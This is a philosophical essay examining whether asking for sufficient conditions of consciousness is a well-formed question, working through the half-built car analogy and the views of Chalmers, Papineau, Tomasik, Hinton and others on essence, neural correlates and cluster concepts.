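# Does it make sense to ask what is sufficient for consciousness?

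## What a sufficient condition for consciousness would be

Consciousness, in the sense that most concerns philosophers, means having experiences. A creature is conscious when there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state such as a toothache or the taste of coffee is conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from wakefulness, alertness and other things called consciousness. Many philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have asked what would be sufficient for it, and others have replied that the question is based on a mistake.

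Suppose someone asks whether a system that has memory, attention and self-monitoring (keeping track of its own states) must be conscious. The answer depends on what she means by "must", which has at least three readings here, and by "conscious", which has several. Even if the answer is yes, she could conclude less than she might expect about systems that lack one or more of the three features.

### Necessary, sufficient and minimal conditions

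A necessary condition for a thing is one without which the thing does not occur. Oxygen, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, is necessary for human life, though people need other things too. A sufficient condition for a property guarantees that whatever meets it has that property. Being a Ford is sufficient for being a car, but not necessary, because Rovers are cars too. By the traditional definition, Cockneys are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells, so being born there is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

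A sufficient condition is minimal if removing any part of it would make it insufficient. For example, current at the socket, a working bulb and a closed switch are together enough for a lamp to light a dark room. If we add "and the carpet is red", the longer list is still sufficient, but it is no longer minimal, because the room would be lit whatever the carpet's color. The short list is minimal, but nothing on it is necessary for light, since a candle could also light the room. The same outcome can therefore have several minimal sufficient conditions.

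Even if memory, attention and self-monitoring are jointly sufficient for consciousness, the last two may be sufficient without memory. A creature with none of the three might be conscious in some other way. A sufficient condition can therefore support the conclusion that a creature is conscious, but to conclude that it isn't, we need a necessary condition that it fails to meet.

### Three strengths of "sufficient"

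One thing can be sufficient for another because of what a word means. If Hilbert is a bachelor, we can conclude that he is unmarried without investigating further. One thing can also be sufficient for another because of what a thing is. Chemists had to discover that H2O is sufficient for water, since the word "water" alone doesn't reveal this. But given that water is H2O, there could not be a glass of H2O with no water in it. Finally, one thing can be sufficient for another because of a law of nature. Water freezes when cooled to zero degrees Celsius at ordinary pressure, but it might not if the laws were different.

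*Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2019) applies this division to consciousness, distinguishing logical, metaphysical and physical sufficiency, though it concedes that philosophers disagree on whether metaphysical sufficiency is a separate kind. The division matters because philosophers can imagine a zombie, a being physically identical to a conscious person but without experience. If a person's physical workings were sufficient for experience by the meaning of the words, the description of a zombie would contradict itself, as "married bachelor" does, but it does not seem to. The paper also considers brain organoids, lab-grown clumps of several million human neurons that resemble parts of a brain. People sensibly ask whether these are conscious, and the paper argues that they would still ask this if someone grew a complete nervous system. By contrast, nobody seriously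 asks whether bachelors are unmarried, because the meaning of the words settles it.

The zombie case leaves the other two strengths of sufficiency open, and philosophers disagree about them. Papineau, in *Theories of Consciousness*, grants that people can imagine a zombie but denies that one is possible: "Even God could not make a zombie." He thinks the right physical state is sufficient for pain in the way that H2O is sufficient for water. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, thinks it is arguable that any physical process could logically occur without experience. But he thinks the laws of nature almost certainly rule this out, so that any being with his brain state would have his kind of conscious state.

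Sufficiency by nature brings sufficiency by law with it, since what could not fail under any laws cannot fail under the actual ones. The reverse does not hold. Sufficiency by law is therefore the weakest of the claims, and it is all that the person with the list needs if she wants to know about systems in the actual world. She can leave the zombies to the philosophers. (The label "physical" for this strength is a little narrow. Chalmers, in his earlier book, leaves room for laws of consciousness that are not physical laws. Philosophers call such supposed basic laws, which link physical states to experiences, psychophysical laws.)

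### "Is" and "produces"

"Process P is consciousness" and "process P produces consciousness" are different claims. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau compares the first to the claim that common salt is sodium chloride. Nobody who accepts this wonders why sodium chloride gives rise to salt, because they are the same substance. Likewise, if pain is the firing of certain neurons, the firing and the pain are one event. If the firing instead produces the pain, they are two things, and it is fair to ask why this firing produces that feeling, or any feeling.

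Everyday talk about the brain leans towards the second picture. Closer To Truth's *Papineau's Mind-Brain Identity* notes that writers commonly say that brains "generate", "yield" or "give rise to" conscious states. But "give rise to" need not imply that picture. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers uses the phrase at least in the sense that anyone who makes the right physical system inevitably gets experience with it, and someone who thinks the two are identical could say the same.

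"P is sufficient for experience" is true on both views, so people who otherwise disagree can all use the phrase, but its truth can't tell them which view is right. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* warns against reading a sufficient condition as a cause. *The correlation/constitution distinction problem* goes further, arguing that no combination of recording from neurons, stimulating them and silencing them can distinguish what merely accompanies an experience from what constitutes it.

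Four views about the nature of consciousness will come up repeatedly, and they line up with this difference.

- Physicalism is the view that conscious states are physical states, in a sense of "physical" broad enough to include functional ones. According to *Nonphysicalist Theories of Consciousness*, most contemporary philosophers are physicalists.
- A functional account describes a state by what causes it, what it does and how its parts work together. Papineau's example is the property of being in some state that bodily damage produces and that leads to avoidance.
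- Dualism is the view that conscious properties exist in addition to all physical properties.
- Illusionism is the view that experience seems to have special inner qualities but does not have them. On the account of Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, both sides can point to the same examples, such as the feel of silk, and disagree about whether the quality that seems to be there really is.

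A dualist can accept a sufficient condition for consciousness. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) defends a form of dualism and also argues that every system with the right functional organization has the same sort of experience, whatever it is made of. He holds that a law of nature links the organization to the experience, and that the two are not identical.

### Graded, borderline, ambiguous, unknown

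A patient is coming round from a general anaesthetic. Four people at the bedside agree that there is no simple answer to whether she is conscious, but each means something different by that.

Her husband means that her experience is faint and will get clearer. He takes consciousness to come in degrees. A property can come in degrees and still have a sharp boundary between having it and lacking it. For example, a jar can hold more or fewer coins, but it either holds at least one or is empty.

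The philosopher by the window means that the patient is a borderline case. Even if someone knew every other fact about her brain and behaviour, the word "conscious" would neither clearly apply to her nor clearly fail to apply. The word "bald" is vague in the same way, since some men are borderline cases even when we know exactly how many hairs they have.

A nurse might say that a patient who opens her eyes when asked is conscious in one sense, but that whether she feels anything is a separate question. The nurse is treating "conscious" as ambiguous. Irvine and Sprevak use a similar distinction, from the philosopher Ned Block. Access consciousness covers abilities such as holding information in working memory, planning, reporting and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which sense she means, but a case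 can still be borderline within that sense.

The anaesthetist means only that she cannot tell whether the patient has experiences. The question has a definite answer that she doesn't know, like the number of coins in a closed jar. This kind of ignorance may be hard to remove. Chalmers notes that researchers rely on what people report, and on much less direct signs in animals. He says no experiment can test these criteria from scratch, because researchers need some such criterion to interpret any result.

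It is easy to infer one of these claims from another. For example, someone might conclude that there is no fact about where consciousness starts from the claim that it comes in degrees, or from the claim that nobody can tell where it starts. Either inference may turn out to be right, but each needs an argument.

### How neuroscientists ask the question

Neuroscientists also use the idea of sufficiency in their search for neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs), which Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990. In *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2025) calls Chalmers's definition of an NCC canonical, along with Crick and Koch's. Chalmers reached his definition by ruling out two alternatives. If an NCC had to be both necessary and sufficient for an experience, then two brain systems that could each support pain without the other would both fail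 to count. If it only had to be sufficient, the whole brain would count as the NCC of every experience, since a total brain state that includes pain guarantees pain. He therefore defines an NCC as a minimal system whose states are sufficient for the corresponding conscious states, meaning that no proper part of the system would also be sufficient.

Chalmers requires a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) to be sufficient only "under conditions C", which means in a normally working brain. He needs this qualification because a brain area can closely track experience without being able to produce it alone. One candidate for the NCC of seeing is the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Some of the evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different picture and experience alternates between the two while the pictures stay the same. Nikos Logothetis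 and colleagues trained monkeys to press bars to show which picture they saw. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, many cells tuned to the unseen picture kept firing. In the inferior temporal cortex, almost all of the activity followed the picture that the monkey reported. Yet hardly anyone believes that this piece of cortex would see anything if it were cut out and kept active in a jar. Chalmers allows unusual stimuli and limited electrical stimulation as tests of an NCC, but he excludes cases of brain damage.

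*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of 37 articles on recordings from electrodes inside human brains, still describes neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs) as the minimal neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept. It also reports that researchers disagree about where NCCs are, and even about whether they include prefrontal regions, at the front of the brain.

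Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, objects to this wording because what researchers find is almost never sufficient for anything by itself. He proposes that they look instead for difference-makers, parts of the brain where an intervention changes experience. He also repeats a point he credits to John Searle, that changing what a creature is conscious of, as most of the experiments do, is different from changing whether it is conscious at all. This seems right, and it bears on the list of memory, attention and self-monitoring. An NCC is sufficient in a brain where everything else already works, so finding one would not settle what is sufficient in a system without such a brain.

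Some people have tried to state a sufficient condition that would cover any system. Maudlin (1989) gives a clear example in *Computation and Consciousness*, though he states it in order to attack it. His "Sufficiency Condition" is what a theory must claim if it holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness. For any type of conscious state φ, there must be a program π, a state τ of the machine's tape (its memory) and a sequence of machine states S[0], S[1], ..., S[N], such that any machine that runs π on τ and goes through that sequence supports φ while the computation runs.

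He also remarks that if a theorist may describe the brain's organization at any level, down to its chemistry, then physicalism guarantees that some description is sufficient for consciousness. Chalmers's point about the whole brain is similar. It is easy to give some sufficient condition, since nearly everyone would accept that being exactly like a waking human being, atom for atom, is enough. But people who ask the question want a condition short enough to state and general enough to apply to a bee, a patient or a machine.

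### The dispute

Suppose investigators have described everything such a system does and how it does it, including what it stores, what it attends to and how it keeps track of itself. Is whether it is conscious a further question? Chalmers thinks explaining all the functions leaves something out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* quotes him as saying that one may still ask why experience accompanies them. He calls the disagreement over this a "Great Divide", and in informal surveys he found two or three people on his side for every one on the other.

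Some philosophers and computer scientists answer that the further question treats consciousness as an essence, a single underlying property that makes all conscious things conscious. They think a half-finished mind, like a half-built car, just does some things and not others. A related view is that the word "conscious" doesn't mark a real division in nature. Papineau doesn't doubt that pain and the taste of chocolate exist, but he says that theories of consciousness in general address "a question that isn't there". Realists hold that a system either has experience or lacks it, whatever anyone calls it. A middle view is that consciousness can have sufficient conditions, which are worth looking for and possible to find, without having a hidden essence.

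## The argument from the half-built car

A mechanic builds a car in stages. She starts with the frame, then adds the wheels, the engine, a transmission to carry the engine's power to the wheels, and finally the steering. After each stage she tests what it can do and writes the results in a table.

| Parts so far | Holds a load | Rolls when pushed | Turns a shaft by itself | Drives forward by itself | Goes where the driver steers |
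|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Frame, wheels | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Frame, wheels, engine | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Frame, wheels, engine, transmission | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| All of these and steering | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

After the engine goes in, a neighbour looks round the door and asks, "But is it a car yet?" If he hasn't seen the table, he may want to know whether the thing will drive, and she can tell him that it won't. But if he has read the table and checked every entry, he has nothing left to find out in the garage. He can only be asking whether people would call this a car, and to settle that he would look in a dictionary or ask other mechanics.

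People sometimes need an answer anyway. The officials who register vehicles have to decide at what stage an unfinished car needs papers, and they may have good reasons for picking one stage over another. They would still be making a rule. (They might also notice that nobody has fitted brakes, so the last row of the table is open to dispute too.)

Brian Tomasik thinks that "Is it conscious?" is the same kind of question. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he shows pictures of an ordinary four-legged table and a rock on a beach, and asks whether the rock is a table if picnickers eat their lunch off it. Everyone can see that this is a dispute about a definition, he says, yet people feel that there must be an objective answer about whether a given mind is conscious. He thinks the two cases don't differ in any fundamental way, and that the dispute over consciousness is "not a factual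 dispute but a definitional one". On this view "conscious" is a cluster concept: the things it applies to have overlapping sets of features, but they needn't all share any one feature.

Tomasik doesn't conclude that anything goes. He compares "consciousness" to "justice", which means different things to different people. Once someone fixes a definition of justice, it is a factual question how just a particular society is, and somebody has to go and look. (He picks his own definition of consciousness partly by asking which processes he cares about morally.)

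Tomasik makes the same point about pain in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014). In 2014 Sneddon and colleagues published a table of the evidence for pain in different groups of animals. They concluded that many animals can have pain-like states, though nobody can be completely certain about any species. Tomasik objects that this treats pain as a further thing that may or may not be present in addition to the features listed in the table. He thinks those features are part of what "pain" means. He advises describing what is known about insects' nervous systems and behaviour instead of answering yes or no to "Do insects feel pain?"

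He then defends Sneddon and colleagues a little. Much of what matters in pain is processing inside the brain, which is hard to inspect, so a researcher could have all the behavioural evidence and still be unsure. Similarly, a mechanic who can't open the bonnet has a real question about what is under it. The comparison with cars applies only when the table is complete, and nobody has come close to completing one for any animal.

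### A slow car and a generator

If the mechanic puts in a weak engine, she gets a slow car that does what other cars do, but less well. If she instead sets the engine on blocks, with no frame or wheels, and connects its shaft to a dynamo, she gets a generator. The generator is complete, and most people would find it more useful than the car during a power cut, so it would be odd to call it forty per cent of a car.

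What she has halfway through also depends on where she starts. If she begins with the frame and wheels, she has a cart for a while. If she begins with the engine, she has something that could pump water. These objects don't all fit on one scale from "not a car" to "car".

Partial minds could differ in both of these ways. Suppose a robot has a camera and can steer around whatever is in front of it, but has hardly any memory. If it remembers what it sees for one second, where a person would remember it for minutes, it is probably fair to compare it to the slow car. It can follow a rolling ball but loses track of it behind a sofa. If it remembers nothing at all, it can't learn, and it can't even detect that the ball is moving, because that requires comparing where the ball is with where it was. This robot is better described as an obstacle detector than as something that sees, but less than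 we do.

A system with memory but no self-monitoring is harder to classify. In a 2025 podcast interview with Steven Bartlett (transcript at The Singju Post), Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, describes a case that helps. He imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm, which it uses to point at an object. Someone puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to the wrong place. When it learns about the prism, it says that the object is really straight ahead, but that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton thinks it would be using "subjective experience" exactly as people do, to tell others how its perception has gone wrong.

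Suppose the machine keeps its perception and memory but loses its self-monitoring. It could still learn from its misses and point further to the left next time. But it couldn't give the report about the prism, because it couldn't tell a fault in its own seeing from a change in where the object is. The machine could therefore still point at things, as a slow car can still drive, but it would lack the part it needs to say how things seem to it.

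McDermott's example in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* separates the same capacities more sharply. A robot is standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. Its model of its surroundings includes a symbol for the robot itself, so it predicts that it will be destroyed unless it rolls away, and it rolls away. A robot without that symbol could predict the explosion just as accurately and stay where it was.

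People who hold this general view disagree about whether to speak of degrees of consciousness. The philosopher Aaron Sloman is against it. He gave a lecture on consciousness at the RSA in London, and Times Higher Education's *Design for a table of the mind* lists "a matter of degree" among the views he considered inadequate. He preferred to speak of a vast cluster of capabilities, including controlling posture, seeing possibilities, and several kinds of memory and learning. Different subsets occur in different organisms and machines, and in the same person at different times, for example in infancy and after a brain injury. He said no subset was unique.

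Tomasik is more comfortable with the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. He compares a human and an insect to a professional race car and a child's toy car, which differ in size, complexity and ability but share some features. The updated text of his *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying in 2017 that consciousness comes in "all sorts of different degrees and varieties". Dennett added that it is "a really preposterous mistake" to think that one property divides the conscious things in the universe from the rest.

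Sloman seems to have the stronger argument. Degrees make sense within a single column of the table, since one memory can last longer than another, but they make less sense for the table as a whole unless someone can say how many seconds of memory equal a given amount of self-monitoring.

### The argument in steps

The case against the question can be put as follows.

1. What people call consciousness involves many capacities, such as perceiving, remembering, attending and self-monitoring, and these occur in different combinations.
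2. A full description of a system would state which of these capacities it has, how well each one works and how they work together.
3. Once the full description is in, no fact about whether the system is conscious remains open.
4. No single capacity, and no single combination of capacities, is shared by everything that people would call conscious and makes it conscious.
5. So if someone has the full description of a half-finished mind and still asks "But is it conscious?", she is asking how to use the word.
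6. "What is sufficient for consciousness?" is a question that research could answer only if some single property settles every case, whatever people choose to mean by "conscious".
7. So the question is malformed, and researchers should ask instead what is sufficient for each capacity.

If the conclusion is right, researchers still have questions to answer. The mechanic can find out by experiment that a frame and wheels are sufficient for rolling, and that an engine is not sufficient for driving. A psychologist or an engineer could find out in the same way what is sufficient for reporting a fault in one's own perception.

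The claim that consciousness involves many capacities is the easiest to accept. In *Unpacking the Suitcase of Consciousness*, Marvin Minsky gives the example of Joan, who is halfway across a street, on her way to deliver a report and thinking about what to say at a meeting. She hears a sound, turns her head and sees a car coming at her. She isn't sure whether to cross or retreat. She has located a sound, recognized a car, kept a plan in mind and compared two ways out of danger. We can easily imagine a person who could do only some of these things. Minsky also quotes Sloman, who says it isn't worth asking how to define consciousness, how it evolved or what its function is, because "there's no one thing for which all the answers would be the same".

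It is less clear whether some of these capacities form a combination that all conscious things share. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik quotes Minsky to support the view that they don't. Minsky says the brain contains hundreds of kinds of machinery, so it would be "a wonderful coincidence" if any everyday word for the mind described something clearly separate. But people had words for gold and water long before chemistry, and each word turned out to refer to a single kind of substance. Minsky's remark is a reason to expect that "conscious" refers to many things, but it doesn't rule out that it refers to one.

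The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that a full description leaves nothing open. This is plainly true of cars, because everything a car does follows from its parts, but realists reply that experience is different in exactly this respect. The car example therefore illustrates the premise without giving a reason to believe it of minds. Defenders of the premise need other grounds, and they have offered several.

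Tomasik imagines stopping a man on the street and describing everything that your brain is doing, down to the firing of each neuron, without using words like "vision" or "feeling". The man would very likely conclude that this machine was not conscious, and he would be wrong. McDermott makes a similar point. When scientists map the nervous systems of very simple creatures, such as leeches, they find computation and no sign of experience. Yet as far as anyone understands the human brain, he says, what goes on there doesn't seem to be different in kind.

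These examples show that the impression of nobody being at home is a bad guide. If it would mislead the man about you, it could also mislead a biologist about a leech. But the examples don't show that the description was complete, and a realist can say the man went wrong because it left the experience out. McDermott half expects this response. He warns that any materialist explanation, even the correct one, will sound like "explaining away", because people's intuitions about matter and about mind are so far apart. He also says he can't supply the evidence that would outweigh those intuitions.

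In a different thought experiment, Hinton asks Bartlett to imagine replacing one of his brain cells with a tiny device that responds to signals from the other cells exactly as the old cell did. Bartlett says he would still be conscious. Hinton then asks at what point he would stop being conscious as devices replaced all the other cells. This is a fairly good argument that the material doesn't matter, but it doesn't support premise 3, since Chalmers agrees about the material and is still a dualist.

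### Life and viruses

A better argument comes from the history of biology. In an interview with University of Toronto Magazine when he was 67, Hinton compared consciousness with life, though he didn't mention oomph or half-built cars. About a hundred years ago, he said, scientists and philosophers supposed that living things had a "life force", which the French philosopher Henri Bergson called *élan vital*. The idea faded once biologists understood genetics and the structure of DNA. Living matter turned out to be ordinary matter in a very complicated arrangement. Hinton expects the idea of consciousness to fade too, and calls it "just a useless concept" for scientific purposes.

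A virus has genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and can copy itself only inside a host's cells. Biologists agree on all of this and still disagree about whether viruses are alive. Nobody expects to settle the disagreement by finding a spark of life inside the virus. Once a virologist has said which features of living things a virus has and which it lacks, she has nothing to add about whether it is really alive.

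So in at least one case, people felt sure of a deep fact that a description of all the workings would leave open, and they stopped feeling this as the workings became clear. Tomasik adds that there was more than one way to stop. People could say that *élan vital* was simply the set of properties that define life, drop it as an imprecise idea, or even say that everything has a trace of it, since atoms also respond to what happens around them. He thinks these positions differ in their words and imagery but agree about the world, and that the same is true of the corresponding positions on consciousness. This is why he can call himself an eliminativist and also insist that consciousness exists. He wants to eliminate the habit of sorting things into conscious and unconscious.

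But this is one precedent, and others turned out differently. Fool's gold looks a lot like gold, and for centuries people asked whether a shiny lump was really gold without being able to say what made the difference. They were asking about the metal rather than the word "gold", and chemists and physicists later discovered that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. A scholar in 1500 could not have told from the questions "Is it really gold?" and "Is it really alive?" that gold has a hidden essence and life does not, and consciousness might resemble either.

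General questions about life were also still worth asking after scientists gave up the idea of a life force. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that living things must store hereditary information in a structure that is stable but doesn't simply repeat, which he called an aperiodic crystal. DNA fits this description well. Schrödinger reached his conclusion by asking what living things in general need, without assuming a life force.

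### What "presupposes an essence" could mean

When people complain that the question about sufficient conditions presupposes an essence, they could mean that the question has no answer unless consciousness has an essence. Or they could mean that the people who ask it are imagining an essence, or that looking for one sends research in the wrong direction. The argument supports some of these complaints much more strongly than others.

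The argument doesn't show that the question has no answer without an essence, and the car example counts against that claim. Cars have no hidden essence, but a frame, wheels, an engine, a transmission, steering and brakes, properly assembled, are sufficient for a car by anyone's standards. A cluster concept can therefore have clear cases, so premise 6 is too strong as it stands.

Hinton illustrates this in the 2025 interview, where he says that people will stop using the term "consciousness" and compares it to "oomph". An Aston Martin has a lot of oomph and a Toyota Corolla doesn't have much. He calls oomph "the kind of essence of a car", but says that to understand cars one has to learn about engines, and that the word "oomph" doesn't explain much. Unlike the car in the garage, his cars are finished. His comparison also leaves room for sufficient conditions, since a powerful engine in a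 light car is sufficient for oomph, and Hinton himself says that the engine gives rise to it. A little later he states a sufficient condition for consciousness when he says that a machine with some self-awareness has some consciousness. Right after that, he denies that consciousness is "a sort of essence that's throughout the universe".

A year later, in June 2026, he went further and said of current AI models, "I believe they're already conscious," according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. This is awkward for someone who expected the term to disappear, but his reason was partly about words. Researchers write that a chatbot was "aware" that they were testing it, and he says that in everyday language this means conscious. Critics answered that a model could recognize a test without experiencing anything, so they evidently thought they were disagreeing with him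 about more than a word.

The argument does threaten the idea of a *minimal* sufficient condition. Suppose the mechanic takes the finished car apart piece by piece. Eventually she will have a heap of parts, but she won't be able to determine by testing them which removal made it stop being a car. People still call it a car when it is standing on bricks with its wheels off. If "conscious" works like this, a long list of capacities may be clearly sufficient, but the shortest sufficient list will depend partly on how we choose to use the word.

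The complaint that people who ask the question are imagining an essence is a claim about their psychology, and it is true of some of them. Hinton thinks most people picture the mind as an inner theatre that only its owner can see. McDermott says that as long as scientists understand the brain poorly, there will be room to assume that some "noncomputational essence" in it makes consciousness happen. In a 1995 passage that Tomasik quotes, Dennett mocks the "mythic light bulb of consciousness", which is either on or off. He argues that there is no principled way to say when it is on, even in adult humans. He thinks wondering whether all mammals probably have consciousness is like wondering whether "any birds are wise or reptiles have gumption".

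Other people ask what is sufficient for consciousness without imagining an inner light. *Minimum computation and data requirements for consciousness*, a forum post, asks which computations an entity must carry out to be conscious. Its author proposed a "self detector", a pattern recognizer with which the entity recognizes itself as the same entity over time. The author meant this as one requirement among several, and someone in the discussion compared it to wheels, which a machine must have to be a car but which don't make it one. Another reader couldn't see why there shouldn't be an entity with subjective experience and no self-knowledge. A third told the author to "taboo" the word "consciousness", that is, to ask the question without it. This was good advice, since the author and the reader who objected might have found that they agreed about self-detectors and differed only over what to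 call conscious. But the author's question had been about computations from the start.

A person with a mistaken picture of something can still ask a good question about it. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. They were wrong, but it still made sense for them to ask what a fire needs.

The argument best supports the complaint about research. If many capacities go under one name, a scientist who finds the brain process behind one of them may announce that she has found the basis of consciousness, and her readers may draw conclusions about all the others. Sloman warns against this when he remarks that the answers are not the same. An account of how attention evolved, for example, needn't explain how self-monitoring evolved. The warning depends on premise 1 but doesn't require settling premise 3, so a realist could accept it too. Studying only separate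 capacities carries some risk, because if consciousness turned out to be like gold, researchers might miss what the capacities had in common. The risk seems small, though, since researchers would need to know about the separate capacities before they could notice a common factor.

### Nobody designed the mind

A car's makers decide what it is for. The mechanic can call the thing in her garage half-built because she knows what it will be when she has finished. But nobody decided what a mind is for, and a bee's mind is not an unfinished human mind. Perhaps the comparison works only because cars have a purpose, in which case we could learn nothing about minds from it.

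Ken McCallion, a reader of the University of Toronto Magazine interview, raised a related point against Hinton. He wrote that machines organize themselves from the top level down, on principles that an organism or another machine has designed into them, while organisms organize themselves from their biochemistry up, in successive layers that nobody plans. This is a broadly fair description of how the two come about, but the mechanic's table doesn't record history. If a freak accident in a scrapyard produced a frame with wheels on it, the frame would roll when pushed. Likewise, nobody made Tomasik's picnic rock for any purpose, and whether it is a table is still only a question about the word.

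If anything, the absence of a designer makes the boundary of "conscious" harder to find. The neighbour could argue that cars are for driving people around, so something that can't be driven isn't a car yet. Someone who asks whether a bee is conscious has no such standard. Natural selection does give parts of animals something like a purpose, as when biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood. But if the bee's brain is for guiding the bee, she can use this to judge whether the brain is working well, not whether the bee is conscious.

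The objection is stronger against premise 2, about the full description. The mechanic knew which tests to run because she knew what cars are for. Someone listing the capacities of a mind has no such guide and could leave a column that matters out of the table. A naturalist listing the features of living things in 1800 would have included growth, movement and reproduction, but not the storage of hereditary information in a molecule, because nobody knew to look for it. A person who has read everything known about bees and still asks whether they are conscious may therefore be asking about more than the meaning of a word. She may be asking whether the table is missing a column, and nobody can currently rule that out.

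## The view that "conscious" draws no line across nature

Papineau accepts that toothache and the taste of chocolate exist, but he doubts that such states share a further property, being conscious, whose nature a theory could discover. If he is right, researchers might learn what is sufficient for pain and for tasting chocolate, and then have nothing left to learn about what is sufficient for consciousness in general.

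### Pain and consciousness in general

He compares being conscious to having a shape. Anything that has a shape has a particular one, such as square or triangular. In the same way, a conscious creature is always in a specific state, such as feeling a pain or seeing an elephant. Theories of consciousness are usually about the general property of being conscious at all. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its contents are available to many parts of the mind at once. On higher-order thought theories, a state is conscious when its owner thinks about it, or at least could. Roger Penrose appeals to quantum events in tiny tubes inside cells.

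Papineau is a physicalist about the specific states because they affect behaviour. Pain, for example, makes people snatch their hands away. But the movement of a hand already has physical causes, and there is no scientific evidence that anything else is needed to produce it. If pain were something additional to those causes, it would have no effect on the movement, so he concludes that pain is one of the physical causes.

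Dualists also have reason to want a general theory. If every conscious state contains a non-physical ingredient, we would like to know which physical processes give rise to it. Chalmers compares the task to nineteenth-century physics, when Maxwell and others found that mechanics could not explain electromagnetism and added it to the basic elements of nature.

Papineau suspects that many theorists who reject dualism still want a theory of consciousness for the same reason dualists do, and he sees a sign of this in their talk of brains "generating" consciousness. He traces the habit to a quirk in how people think about their own experiences, which makes physicalism feel wrong even to those who accept it. Such verbs are weak evidence, but his main argument doesn't depend on them. He also considers physicalists who speak carefully and have a good model in the explanation of temperature. Physicists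 explained temperature as the average energy of moving molecules, without adding anything to nature, and these physicalists hope to find out what consciousness is in the same way.

### Testing a theory against ourselves

Papineau looks at how people test theories of consciousness. On one theory, a state is conscious if it represents something. Critics object that we are aware of anger and elation, which don't obviously represent anything. Defenders answer that anger represents somebody's action as unjust. Critics then point out that early visual processing also represents things, though nobody is aware of it, and defenders narrow the theory to exclude it. Both sides assume that a good theory will pick out the states people are inwardly aware of, and no others.

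He uses "inward awareness" to mean the abilities to recognize a state when we are in it and to imagine it when we aren't. We can do both with a toothache but neither with high blood pressure. Suppose people also had a sense for ultrasound that guided their behavior, but that nobody could notice or imagine. Classifying this sense as conscious would count against a theory.

Papineau finds it puzzling that a theory about feeling should be judged by how well it fits the states that people can think about. Most people believe that a cat can be in pain without having any thoughts about pain. Thinking about one's own states is self-consciousness, which seems to require more than simply having them.

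One possible answer is that "conscious" just means available to such thoughts, but then cats and one-year-old children would not be conscious. Papineau says it makes little sense to suppose that reflecting on a concept could show that it isn't like anything to be a baby that has hurt itself.

A better answer is that inward awareness works like observation. It gives researchers a sample of conscious states, and they can look for what those states have in common, as chemists did with water. They can then use the resulting theory to correct parts of the sample, just as chemists had to exclude a few things that people had taken for water. Papineau has to show why this method won't work for consciousness.

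### A rhythm of 35 to 75 Hertz

Suppose, to use Papineau's hypothetical example, that neuroscientists found that people are inwardly aware of exactly those states that involve oscillations of 35 to 75 Hertz in the sensory cortex. A researcher then wants to know whether a lobster, which has no cortex, is conscious. She could look for the same frequency in the lobster's nerves, for a different rhythm that does the same job, or for the job done without any rhythm. She could also look for the frequency alone, but then the mains electricity supply in most of Europe would count as conscious, because it runs at 50 Hertz. She can't tell from the human finding which of these to choose.

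Switching from brain rhythms to functions doesn't solve her problem. Perhaps all the states we are aware of represent the world in a way that guides our decisions. A lobster's states might guide its behaviour more crudely, and she would still have to decide whether that was close enough.

Papineau thinks this problem goes deeper than the ordinary trouble with small samples. People who investigated water already knew roughly how it behaves, including that it is wet, colourless and odourless, and they were looking for whatever makes a liquid behave like that. If all their samples had come from wells in Kent, they would not have concluded that water has to come from Kent. Physicists likewise knew that temperature rises when something absorbs heat, evens out in a closed system, and produces boiling and freezing at its extremes.

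He says everyday thought contains hardly any ideas of this kind about consciousness. People know that injury causes pain and that pain leads to avoidance, but they have no comparable idea of what being conscious does. They can list pains, itches and moods and say "one of those", but a list gives no rule for classifying new cases.

People can introspect and imagine all of the listed states, because that is how researchers chose them. A theorist might reply that the states do have this one thing in common, but the selection guaranteed it, just as a telephone survey includes only people who have telephones.

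The easiest part of this argument to attack is probably the claim that we have almost no prior idea of what consciousness does. Most of us would say that a patient under a general anaesthetic can't weigh up a choice or follow a conversation because she isn't conscious. That is at least a rough idea of what consciousness does, and philosophers who treat consciousness as a natural kind think it is enough to start with. Papineau could answer that this idea concerns what people can do when awake, and doesn't settle how much of that a lobster would have to be able to do to count as conscious.

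### The television camera

Papineau thinks that we know what some of our states are like because the brain connects them to introspection and imagination. He doesn't treat inward awareness as a kind of observation, since observation needs an object, and we may then be tempted to think that this object is consciousness itself. He thinks the states need no special glow for introspection to detect, just as an event needs no glow to appear on television, only cameras and transmitters that connect it to the screen. When someone imagines a colour, for example, her brain may partly reactivate the same areas that seeing the colour activated. When she recognizes it, her brain may compare it with a stored template.

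Suppose surgeons connected a patient's blood pressure to her introspection and imagination, so that she could recognize a surge and imagine it the next day. On Papineau's account, she would then know what high blood pressure is like, though nothing about the blood pressure itself had changed. A critic might reply that the surgeons had created a new sensation, and that this sensation was conscious rather than the blood pressure.

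The analogy shows that we could be inwardly aware of our states without detecting any property common to them, so our awareness isn't evidence that they share one. It doesn't show that there is no glow, because cameras would transmit events just as well if some events did glow.

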